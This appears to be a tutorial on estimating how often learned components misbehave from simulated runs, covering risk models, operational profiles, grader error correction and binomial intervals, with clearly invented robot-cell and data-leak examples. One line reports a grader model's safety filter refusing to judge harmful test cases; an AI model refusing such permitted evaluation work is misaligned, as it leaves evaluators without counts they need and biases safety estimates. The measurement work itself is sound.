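# Estimating how often a learned component misbehaves from many simulated runs

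## What is being estimated, and the example used throughout

A learned component of a system is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include the vision network that finds people in a robot's camera image and the language model inside a customer-service program. Such components make mistakes, and the people responsible for the whole system need to know how often those mistakes will lead to harm. Engineers can estimate this by building a simulation, which is a software copy of the system and its surroundings. They execute it thousands or millions of times under varying conditions, count the executions that end badly, and use that count to estimate the probability of a bad outcome in real use. A run is one simulated execution, with one setting of the conditions and one random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events).

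Counting the runs in which the component misbehaves is easy, but turning that count into a probability is harder, because engineers rarely simulate situations in the proportions that will occur in real use, and no simulator matches the world exactly.

### Why hazards need a likelihood

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an arm that swings heavy parts around near a person. Safety engineers rank hazards by how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, and the law increasingly requires this. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury, and requires manufacturers to estimate both before deciding whether a machine needs more protection. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Regulation applies from 20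 January 2027 and that its special provisions for machine learning cover only systems that keep learning in use. A vision network whose training ended before it was sold still falls under the general duty to assess risk.

The US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, turns the idea into a grid. It has four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic (a death, for instance), and six probability levels, from frequent down to eliminated. Each combination has a risk level. A catastrophic outcome is a serious risk if its probability is "remote", but only a medium risk if it is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A representative of the system's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious risk, but the standard doesn't require this for a medium one. An error in the estimated probability can therefore change who has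 to agree before the system goes into service.

Engineers keep these judgements in a risk model, a structured record of situations, the harmful events that can follow, and the likelihood and consequences of each event. Engineers need a way to estimate those likelihoods.

### Why a learned component's likelihood must be measured

An engineer assessing a brake or a relay can start from records of how often units of that type have failed, and conventional software at least has a written specification to check the code against. A learned component has no such specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the training examples stand in for one, and that they are always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. It is also unclear how anyone would write the specification, since it would have to define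 in terms of pixels what it is for an image to contain a car or a hand. Verification has to rely on testing because existing methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow classes of disturbance, such as small changes to pixel values, and do not scale to large networks.

*MIL-STD-882E* is more pessimistic about software of any kind. It says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers who follow the standard grade software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control the software has over the hardware.

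I think it is fair to call this half right.

Unlike a bearing, software does not wear out, and a program that draws no random numbers either always fails on a given input or never does. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often its surroundings produce inputs that it handles badly, and engineers can sample those surroundings. The standard's warning is still a reason not to carry a rate over from one factory to another, because the rate depends on both the component and its surroundings. Wolny and colleagues, who discuss a machine that relies on AI to detect people, describe the likelihood of the dangerous situations a system will meet as a typical unknown.

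### A loop for collaborative robots

The proposal to use simulation to estimate the likelihoods in a risk model comes from work on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeating process of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. The same group had sketched the approach a year earlier, using a robot arm and a camera as the example.

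The process starts from a model in RiskML, a language for drawing risks as a network of connected concepts. Goals are what the people concerned want, such as a finished part and an unhurt operator. Events are occurrences that would damage a goal. Situations are conditions that expose the system to an event, and indicators are measurements that help show whether a situation holds. The group added another concept, the domain feature, which is a measurable property of the surroundings that can affect the component. One example is light level, because in a dim room, below 100 lux, a vision network may miss things it would find in daylight. Another is how much of the operator's hand the camera can see.

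Once the risk model includes a dangerous situation, engineers simulate it many times with varying domain features and label each run compliant or non-compliant with the safety requirement. They use the labelled runs to estimate the likelihood of failure, with a credible interval (a range of plausible values), and use a decision tree to extract rules about the conditions in which failures occur. They then add the estimated likelihood to the risk model to help decide which hazards to reduce first.

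Both publications are vision papers. A prototype exists in the robot simulator CoppeliaSim, but the group did not compare its likelihoods with the frequency of events in a working factory. The work therefore does not show whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. The National Academies apply the same test to a learned component's own predictions. If the component gives a 0.99 probability that a pedestrian will head for one of several places, the pedestrian should do so 99 times in 100. The test requires many forecasts and a record of what followed each one.

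### An invented robot cell

The example and all its figures are invented. A robot arm and a person work at one bench. A camera watches the bench, a vision network locates the person's body and hands, and a conventional controller slows or stops the arm when either comes too near. One unit of use is one work cycle, in which the arm fetches a part, places it and returns.

The risk event is the harmful or forbidden event, at the level of the whole system, that engineers check for in each run. In the invented cell, it occurs when any part of the person is closer to the moving arm than the protective distance, which is the minimum gap the cell's designers have set. Real standards now cover such gaps more fully than when the RiskML proposal appeared. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO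 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition adds a definition of separation distance and incorporates part of ISO/TS 15066, a previously separate 2016 specification for collaborative work.

Misbehaviour is a narrower term, meaning output of the learned component that departs from what its designers require. In the cell, the network misbehaves when it misses a hand or reports it in the wrong place. Misbehaviour often does no harm, because the arm may be at the far end of the bench at the time. The risk event can also happen without misbehaviour, if the network reports the hand correctly but the person lunges faster than the arm can brake. Counting the network's errors therefore can't replace counting risk events.

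The conditions in the invented cell fall into three groups:

- **Dark:** the light is below 100 lux. This holds in 0.1% of work cycles.
- **Hand partly hidden:** the bench is lit, but something blocks part of the camera's view of a hand. This holds in 2% of cycles.
- **Ordinary:** everything else, 97.9% of cycles.

These percentages are a simple operational profile, the probability distribution of the conditions in which the system will be used. They also show why simulation is useful. If a work cycle took a minute, the real cell would have to run continuously for nearly two years to complete a thousand dark cycles, and a person would have to stand beside the arm during every dark cycle.

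### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Suppose the engineers run 1,000 simulations of the invented cell. They expect trouble in the dark, so they simulate dark conditions in half of the runs. Suppose also, purely for the arithmetic, that the simulator is perfect and that the table gives the true chance of the risk event in each group.

| Conditions | Chance of the risk event per cycle | Runs in the campaign | Expected failures in the campaign | Expected risk events per million real cycles |
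|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 10% | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Hand partly hidden | 0.5% | 400 | 2 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 0.001% | 100 | almost 0 | about 10 |
| All | | 1,000 | about 52 | about 210 |

The campaign failure share is the fraction of runs in the campaign that failed, here about 5.2%. It depends on how the engineers divided their runs. If they had done 900 runs in the dark, the share would have been about 9% with the same robot and network.

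A conditional failure probability is the probability of the risk event given one group of conditions, such as 10% in the dark. Adding more dark runs does not change this probability, but it makes the estimate more precise. It is the quantity most directly estimated by simulating one situation many times, as the RiskML loop does.

The failure probability, written θ, is the probability of the risk event per unit of use under the operational profile. To get it, the engineers weight each conditional probability by how often its conditions arise:

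θ = (0.001 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.005) + (0.979 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.00021

That is 0.021% of cycles, or about 1 in 4,800. The campaign failure share of 5.2% is about 250 times as large, so using it in the risk model would badly overstate the danger. The failure share from a campaign made up mostly of ordinary runs could just as easily understate it.

The campaign's failure counts are also a poor guide to which conditions cause the most failures in real use. Dark rooms and partly hidden hands contribute equally in real use, because hands are partly hidden twenty times as often as the room is dark. In the campaign, however, dark runs produced 25 times as many failures as runs with a hidden hand. Those counts alone would favor spending the safety budget on lamps, though a second camera might do as much good.

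Calibration can mislead in a similar way. A forecaster who gave every cycle a 0.021% chance of the risk event would be calibrated over all cycles but would be no help in choosing between lamps and cameras. To help with that choice, the forecasts must also match the frequencies within each group.

Such numbers can differ widely in a real system. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that uses camera images to predict where a person's joints will be over the next fraction of a second. It draws a sphere around each prediction, large enough that the joint should almost always lie inside. A controller lets the robot arm move only if the arm could stop before its path overlaps the predicted space around the person. A prediction failure, which counts as misbehaviour here, occurs when a joint ends up outside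 its sphere. A dangerous failure occurs when the arm touches the person even though the controller had judged the movement safe.

The team first tested the predictions on recorded human motion and found 436 failures, which put the chance of a prediction failure at no more than about 1.3% per safety check. They then replayed the failed predictions around a simulated robot 265 billion times, at random positions and angles, and four of those placements ended in a dangerous failure. The controller makes 900,000 checks an hour. The team multiplied the chance of a prediction failure per check, the chance that a failed prediction leads to a dangerous failure, and the number of checks per hour. Allowing for random variation, they got an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every million hours.

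A factory owner would have learned little from either the 1.3% or the four contacts in 265 billion alone. The change in the rate of misbehaviour is also a poor guide to the change in danger. When the team replaced their calibrated spheres with ones from a textbook formula, prediction failures became about 14 times as common, while the bound on dangerous failures per hour rose roughly 17,000-fold.

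The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ also depends on an assumed operational profile, in which a person is always within 10 metres of the robot and is in its path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. A busier cell would need a new calculation. The test motions all came from one person in the dataset, so the bound's stated confidence of 99.999% covers chance variation in that person's recorded movements but little of the variation between people. Thumm and colleagues describe the result as necessary but not sufficient for the safety level that collaborative robots commonly have to reach.

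For the invented cell, where nobody knows the true chances in advance, the work runs in this order:

1. Define the risk event, the unit of use, the operating conditions and the detector, which is the rule, monitor or grading model that labels each run.
2. Turn counted failures into a probability when the runs are a random sample.
3. Correct the estimate when a search for failures chose the runs.
4. Reach the failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary sampling.
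5. Adjust the simulated rates with real trials.
6. Check the forecasts against what happens after release.
7. Enter the estimates in the risk model and revise the list of hazards.

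## Defining the event, the unit of use, the operating conditions and the detector

Engineers have to define the event, the unit of use, the operating conditions and the detector before the first run. If any of these is chosen badly, extra runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct it.

### An event that a program can check

In the hypothetical robot cell, whose figures are all invented, the risk event is a breach of the protective distance. Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, define an event for their own robot arm in the same way, as a condition on the protective distance specified in ISO/TS 15066. The condition does not include the vision network, so the network's errors count only when they pass through the controller and change a measurable distance.

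To word the definition of the event precisely, the engineers must decide at what speed the arm counts as moving, whether a part in the gripper belongs to the arm, and whether two dips below the limit in one cycle count as one event or two. If they decide after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose the answers that make the results look better.

Scoring the network on recorded images takes less work than running a simulator, but the scores can overstate or understate the danger. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, point out that a self-driving car's failure to see a pedestrian matters less if the pedestrian is somewhere the car cannot drive. A plain count of errors would therefore overstate the danger. For steering networks, image scores can understate it. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep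 Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared scores on fixed images with what happened when the network drove a simulated car. Large prediction errors on the images always led to severe safety violations, but many violations in the simulator did not show up in the image scores. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that errors that look acceptable on single images accumulate while the car is moving.

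A badly chosen event can also count accidents caused by the simulator. *AETHER* (2026) tested four planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's path, in reconstructed traffic. When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle drove into a test car that had left its own recorded path. When the surrounding vehicles could react, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, an increase that could be due to chance. Defining the event as "any collision" would therefore have counted mainly collisions caused by the replay. The robot cell would have the same problem if its simulated person followed a recorded path and did not react to the arm.

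### Which events the component causes

The failure probability θ covers every risk event, whatever its cause. To decide whether a better network would help, the engineers also need to know how many of those events depend on the network's errors. They can find out by repeating each failed run with the same seed and a perfect component in place of the learned one. This is easy in a simulator, which already has the true positions of the person's hands and can pass them to the controller. The events that no longer happen are the ones that depended on the network's errors.

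Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, ran this kind of comparison on a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car finished all 54 safely when it used the simulator's true positions. When it used learned vision, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in 45 of them and finished safely only in the nine with clear weather, so all 45 failures can be traced to perception. These results don't show that the car fails 83% of the time, because the team deliberately made five of the six kinds of weather extreme.

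Suppose that the engineers of the invented cell simulate a million cycles in realistic proportions and see 210 risk events. When they rerun those 210 cycles with perfect vision, 170 of the events no longer occur and 40 remain, mostly because people lunge faster than the arm can brake. A perfect network would leave more than 40 events per million, because the real network sometimes stops the arm for a hand that isn't there, and some of those stops will have prevented an event by luck. To find such cases, the engineers must also rerun the successful cycles, or a random sample of them. If perfect vision turns 15 successes into failures, a perfect network would leave 55 events per million.

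Each source of chance in the reruns needs its own stream of random numbers. If the person's movements and the camera's noise share a stream, removing the noise shifts every later draw, and the simulated person reaches for a different part. The perfect component should also take as long to respond as the real one, or the comparison will mix the effects of the network's inaccuracy with those of its slowness.

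A collision also can't always be attributed to a single component. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) traced some collisions of Apollo, a self-driving software system, to weak neural networks, some to flawed design, and others to bad code combined with poor perception. Fixing either of two parts may prevent the same collision, which then counts against both, so the shares attributed to each part can add up to more than 100%.

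Replacing other parts in turn is therefore worthwhile. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) kept the imperfect vision of UniAD, a learned driving model, and replaced only its planner. Nine of sixteen textbook planners drove better than the learned one. In one scene a car stands still 20 metres ahead, and the learned planner drives into it after four seconds. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) likewise reports that failures often concentrate in the planning module.

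The run with a perfect component is useful for diagnosis but a poor substitute for the main test. In the examples from *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020), a planner given perfect information avoided every collision but crashed when the simulation included realistic mistakes about where other vehicles would go.

### Per cycle, per hour or per conversation

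A probability means little without a stated unit of use. The choice of unit also determines which mathematical model fits, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain for self-driving vehicles in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

When use comes in separate trials, the natural model is Bernoulli, in which each trial contains the event with the same probability θ, independently of the others. A particular sequence of t trials, k of which contain the event, then has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ. When exposure is continuous, as with hours of operation, the natural model is Poisson, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate λ, and the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT).

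| Unit | Usual model | Where it fits | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work cycle | Bernoulli | A repeated task with a clear start and end | Neighbouring cycles share a cause, such as a failed lamp |
| Scenario | Bernoulli | Test cases for road vehicles | Scenarios overlap on a real journey and differ in length |
| Hour | Poisson | Comparison with limits stated per hour | Idle hours dilute the rate |
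| Conversation | Bernoulli | A chat service | Long conversations give more chances, and memory links one to the next |

The two models give almost the same results for rare events. An eight-hour shift in the invented cell has 480 one-minute cycles, so at θ = 0.00021 the engineers expect 0.10 events per shift, and both models give a 9.6% chance of at least one.

Independence is the assumption that fails most easily. Dark cycles make up 0.1% of the cell's use and produce an event 10% of the time, which comes to 48 events in 1,000 shifts. If single cycles went dark at random, those events would fall in about 47 different shifts. If the cause is a lamp that stays broken for a whole shift, all 48 fall in one shift. The average rate is the same, but the 1,000 shifts then provide only one independent observation of darkness, while the Bernoulli model assumes 480. An interval that treats the cycles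 as separate trials will be much too narrow, so the engineers should use the shift as the unit when they calculate the uncertainty.

Dependence between units is most serious when the units are very short. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) expects a system that overestimates a distance at one moment to be more likely to overestimate it at the next. Suppose that the cell's network misses a hand in 1% of camera frames and that the arm fails to stop only after five misses in a row. If misses are independent between frames, the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If half the misses come from a glove the colour of the bench, which the network misses in every frame, the chance is about one in 200.

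*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied language-model agents that carry memories from earlier work into later requests. In an audit of 855 cases, a human annotator judged 83 responses unsafe when the agent had no memories and 177 when it had them. A user's first and hundredth conversations with such an agent are different trials with different probabilities of misbehavior. If every test run starts with an empty memory, the runs estimate only the probability for the first conversation.

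Software updates also break the assumption of a constant probability, because runs of last month's version are runs of a different system. Zhao and colleagues still consider both models useful approximations. They leave open whether a scenario is a better unit for vehicles than a whole trip. For the cell, the work cycle is a convenient unit as long as the engineers keep track of which cycles share a lamp.

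### How often each condition will arise

Zhao and colleagues define the failure probability as an integral over all the conditions that the system can meet:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is one complete setting of the conditions, I(x) is 1 if the system fails under that setting and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the operational profile, which gives more weight to common settings than to rare ones. If the outcome under a setting depends on the seed, the probability of failure under that setting replaces I(x). When engineers divide the conditions into groups, the integral becomes the weighted sum that gave 0.00021 for the invented cell.

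Engineers often have only a list of permitted conditions, which the vehicle industry calls an operational design domain. Zhao and colleagues describe this list as an operational profile without the distribution. The list may include dim light, for example, but not how often it occurs.

Sampling evenly from the list implicitly assumes a profile in which every condition is equally common. Adigun and colleagues suggest a light level range of 100 to 10,000 lux. Sampling evenly over that range would put only 9% of the runs below 1,000 lux, although most indoor workshops are below that level nearly all the time.

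Engineers can estimate the profile from data collected in an existing workshop. A light sensor can log every cycle there, but a month's log may contain one lamp failure or none, too few to estimate the failure rate well. Partly hidden hands are harder to log because the only instrument that detects hands is the vision network, which misses the hidden ones, so a person has to label a random sample of frames. When no cell exists yet, engineers can watch people do the job by hand or ask them about it, though people remember a dramatic breakdown better than how often it happens.

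Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. Asking several experts separately for a range, then calculating θ at both ends of it, is more honest than pressing them for one number.

A common mistake in building the profile is to treat each feature separately. Suppose that in the dark the risk event occurs in 5% of cycles when the hands are in full view and in 30% when they are partly hidden. Hands are partly hidden in about 2% of all cycles, and an engineer who assumes that the same rate applies in the dark will calculate a dark-cycle probability of 5.5%. But people lean in to see better when the light fails. If this hides their hands in 20% of dark cycles, the true probability is 10%. The estimate is too low by almost half, even though each feature's own distribution is correct. An engineer can avoid this error by using logs that record light and hand visibility together for each cycle, rather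 than separate averages.

Profiles also change over time. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as causes, and list estimating and updating the profile among the open problems for self-driving vehicles. In a factory, the cause may be a new product or the robot itself. Adigun and colleagues note that the conditions can change as people come to rely on the machine's decisions. For example, an operator who learns to trust the arm may begin to stand closer to it.

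If engineers store the result of every run together with its conditions, they can reweight those results when the expected operating conditions change, without running the network again. Schwerdtner and colleagues propose this method, but tested it only on classifiers of small images. Their risk measure is average damage, which equals the probability of a risk event if each such event counts as damage of 1 and everything else as 0. Reweighting cannot supply results for conditions that nobody simulated.

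### A detector that makes mistakes

In the robot cell, the detector is a few lines of code that compare true positions in the simulator. It can still miss an event that happens between recorded positions. If the simulator records positions every 50 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 10 centimetres from one record to the next.

A language model produces text, so the risk event can't be detected by checking coordinates. Usually another language model, called a grader or judge, reads each conversation and decides whether it contains the event. Graders miss some real events and flag some harmless conversations. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real events that the grader flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged.

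Flags therefore come from two places. A fraction θ of conversations contain the event, and the grader flags Se of those. The remaining 1 − θ are harmless, and it wrongly flags 1 − Sp of those. The flagged share q is

q = θ Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

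Take an invented customer-service model whose risk event is revealing one customer's details to another. Its developers simulate 100,000 conversations in realistic proportions, and the grader flags 500 of them, or 0.5%. If Se is 0.80 and Sp is 0.997, then

θ = (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.997 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.797 ≈ 0.0025

The estimated leak rate is 0.25%, half the share of conversations flagged. About 251 conversations contain a leak, and the grader flags 201 of them. It also flags 299 harmless ones, so about 60% of its flags are false.

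A grader that does very well in testing can still produce mostly false flags. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99.6% of this grader's flags would be correct. In the simulated conversations, only 40% are correct, because harmless conversations outnumber leaks by about 400 to 1. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, makes the same point and recalculates the share of correct flags for settings in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful.

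The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If Sp is 0.995 instead of 0.997, false alarms account for all 500 flags and the estimate is zero. If Sp is 0.999, the estimate is 0.50%. Sensitivity matters far less. Raising Se from 0.70 to 0.90 only lowers the estimate from 0.29% to 0.22%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the relative importance of errors in sensitivity and in the false-alarm rate as θ to 1 − θ. For the invented model, an error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate about 400 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

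### Putting the grader's uncertainty into the interval

Nobody knows Se and Sp exactly. Developers estimate them from a calibration set, conversations that both people and the grader have labelled. Lee and colleagues carry that uncertainty into the result with an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

Var(θ) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

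Here n is the number of graded conversations, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful ones in the calibration set. With 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful examples, the invented estimate of 0.25% has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval runs from zero to 0.7%. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so grading another million conversations would hardly narrow the interval. Labelling 10,000 harmless examples would narrow it to about 0.1% to 0.4%. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures before applying the formula. In their simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw flagged share almost never did.

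*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculated its interval by resampling. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made similar points. In calibration, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study redrew the 82 reviewed papers with replacement, drew new values of Se and Sp at random to reflect the uncertainty from the small calibration set, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. The study redrew whole papers because comments on the same paper resemble each other, and developers of a chat service could redraw whole users for the same reason. A specificity estimate based on three errors in 94 pairs would be far too crude for an event as rare as the invented data leak.

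Sometimes the question is only whether θ lies below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of conversations that would be flagged if θ were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in both data sets. For a limit of 0.5%, that share is 0.70% with the invented grader. With 1,000 harmless calibration examples, the flagged share must be below 0.41% for the developers to call the model acceptable with a 5% risk of error, so the observed flagged share of 0.5% is too high. With 10,000 examples, the threshold rises to 0.59% and the model passes.

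Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the same human labels would give without it. The invented grader fails their test. A direct human count in a random sample would have about half the variance of the corrected estimate, because the grader raises more false alarms than there are events to find.

The grader is still useful for sorting. People can read all 500 flagged conversations, which removes the false alarms and leaves the 201 real leaks. They then have to estimate how many leaks the grader missed in the other 99,500. Suppose they read 1,000 of those, chosen at random, and find no leaks. If a fraction p of unflagged conversations contained a leak, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. The clean sample is therefore consistent with nearly 300 missed leaks, more than the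 number found. In the invented case the grader missed 50, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

### When the grader's error rates change

All these corrections assume that the grader has the same error rates on the runs as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that their method stays unbiased when the event's frequency differs between the calibration set and the runs, so developers can fill the calibration set with harmful examples. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, starts from the grader's average and adds the average gap between human and grader labels in the calibration set. It has lower variance in some settings but becomes biased when the two frequencies differ.

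The correction fails when the grader's error rates vary with the material being graded, as graders' error rates do. In the audit of agents with memory, the grader's specificity was 95.5% for responses produced without memory and 83.5% for those produced with it. Applying the no-memory error rates to the responses with memory would give an unsafe share of 32%, whereas the human annotator found 21%.

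Comparisons between models are especially easy to get wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two graders to compare the accuracy of two small language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Corrected estimates that used the same grader error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Both estimates were further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and the correction magnified this mismatch by dividing it by Se + Sp − 1, which was small. A version of prediction-powered inference calibrated separately for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 14 points.

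The two papers are compatible. A shared calibration set is defensible when only the rate of harmful requests changes, but much less defensible when the system itself has changed. Fiedler recommends reporting Se, Sp and Se + Sp − 1 with their intervals, and making a weaker claim when they look poor.

The direction of a grader's errors is as hard to predict as their size. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, found that one grader, Fanar, missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it raised false alarms when it was given no worked examples. Another grader's errors were mostly false alarms. In addition, one grader's safety filter often refused to judge the harmful cases at all. If developers exclude those refusals, their count will omit harmful cases that it was meant to include.

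Shen and colleagues try to get a more accurate estimate from a small number of human labels. They estimate θ, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together, and keep the last two within ranges that are plausible given the labelled examples. On two real data sets, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Estimating the error rates separately for conversations that the grader found easy and hard increased the reduction to as much as 30%. If the ranges are wrong, the method introduces a small bias. It helps when labels are expensive, but it would not fix the invented data-leak estimate, which has too few harmless examples checked by a person.

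## From counted failures to a probability, when the runs are a random sample

In the simplest campaign, the simulator draws the conditions of each run at random from the operational profile. Dark cycles then occur as often in the simulator as they will in the factory, so the campaign failure share estimates the failure probability θ directly. A campaign needs weights only if it favours some conditions over others.

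The calculation uses the Bernoulli model, so it assumes that the runs are independent and all have the same probability of a risk event. Dark cycles don't break this assumption, because every run has the same chance of being dark before the simulator draws its conditions. The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change and that the detector labels every run correctly.

If engineers repair the software during the campaign, they have to restart the count, and only a long period of failure-free running after the repair restores confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program.

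### The estimate and its error

If each run fails with probability θ, a particular sequence with k failures in n runs has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is largest when θ equals k/n, so the natural estimate of θ is the share of runs that failed. The estimate's standard error, its typical distance from the true value, is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Dividing by θ gives the relative error, which for rare events is close to 1/√(nθ), or about 1/√k.

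Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Five failures give a relative error of about 45%, and 100 failures give about 10%, whether they came from ten thousand runs or ten million. In the invented cell, where θ is 0.00021, collecting 100 failures takes about 476,000 runs.

Suppose the cell's engineers begin with a pilot of 3,000 runs on an early version of the network. (The pilot is invented too, and the chances in the earlier table don't apply to this version.) The simulator draws 3 dark cycles, 60 with a partly hidden hand and 2,937 ordinary ones. The detector finds five risk events, none of them in an ordinary cycle. The estimated chance of a risk event per cycle is 5/3,000, or about 0.17%.

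### An exact interval, and a bound when nothing fails

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard exact interval in 1934. For the pilot's five failures, the upper end of the 95% interval is the value of θ at which five or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the value at which five or more would. The interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.39%, a sevenfold range. Whatever the true θ is, intervals built this way contain it at least 95% of the time.

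When no run fails, the estimate k/n is zero, which nobody should enter in a risk model. The upper bound is still informative. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − θ)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so any θ above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. These bounds put the whole risk of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval reserves half of it for the lower end, so its upper end after no failures is 3.7/n.

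The 2,937 clean ordinary runs give an upper bound of about 0.1%. Ordinary cycles make up almost all of the cell's use, so they could still account for up to about 1,000 risk events per million cycles. The estimate for all conditions together is only about 1,700 per million, so the pilot can't show that ordinary cycles are harmless. It gives even less information about the dark. If one of the three dark runs failed, the exact interval would run from about 1% to 91%.

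### Why the usual formula fails

Many textbooks teach a quicker method, the Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, but counts of rare events are lopsided because they can't fall below zero and can rise well above their average. For the pilot, the Wald interval is 0.02% to 0.31%, which is too low at both ends. If no runs fail, the interval contains only zero.

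The method's reliability can also change sharply with a small change in θ. Suppose the true θ is 0.1% and the engineers do 3,000 runs, so they expect three failures. If they see none or one, which happens 20% of the time, the whole interval lies below the true value. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true value only about 80% of the time. If θ is 0.097% instead, the interval after one failure extends just far enough to include it, and the method's intervals contain θ 94% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour chaotic and say that textbooks give misleading advice about when the Wald interval is safe.

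For small samples, they recommend the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that θ. For the pilot, this interval runs from 0.07% to 0.39%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated thousands of test sets with 3 to 100 questions and reached a similar conclusion for language models. At the smallest sizes, only the Bayesian and Wilson intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

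A sample with five failures is small for this purpose, even if it contains three thousand runs. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the normal approximation becomes unreliable when failures are rare.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineers believe about θ before the runs. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because it makes the update simple. After k failures in n runs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its mean is

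(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the data. Two common choices, both meant to represent no prior knowledge of the failure probability, are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). The choice between them hardly matters for the pilot, where they give posterior means of 0.20% and 0.18%.

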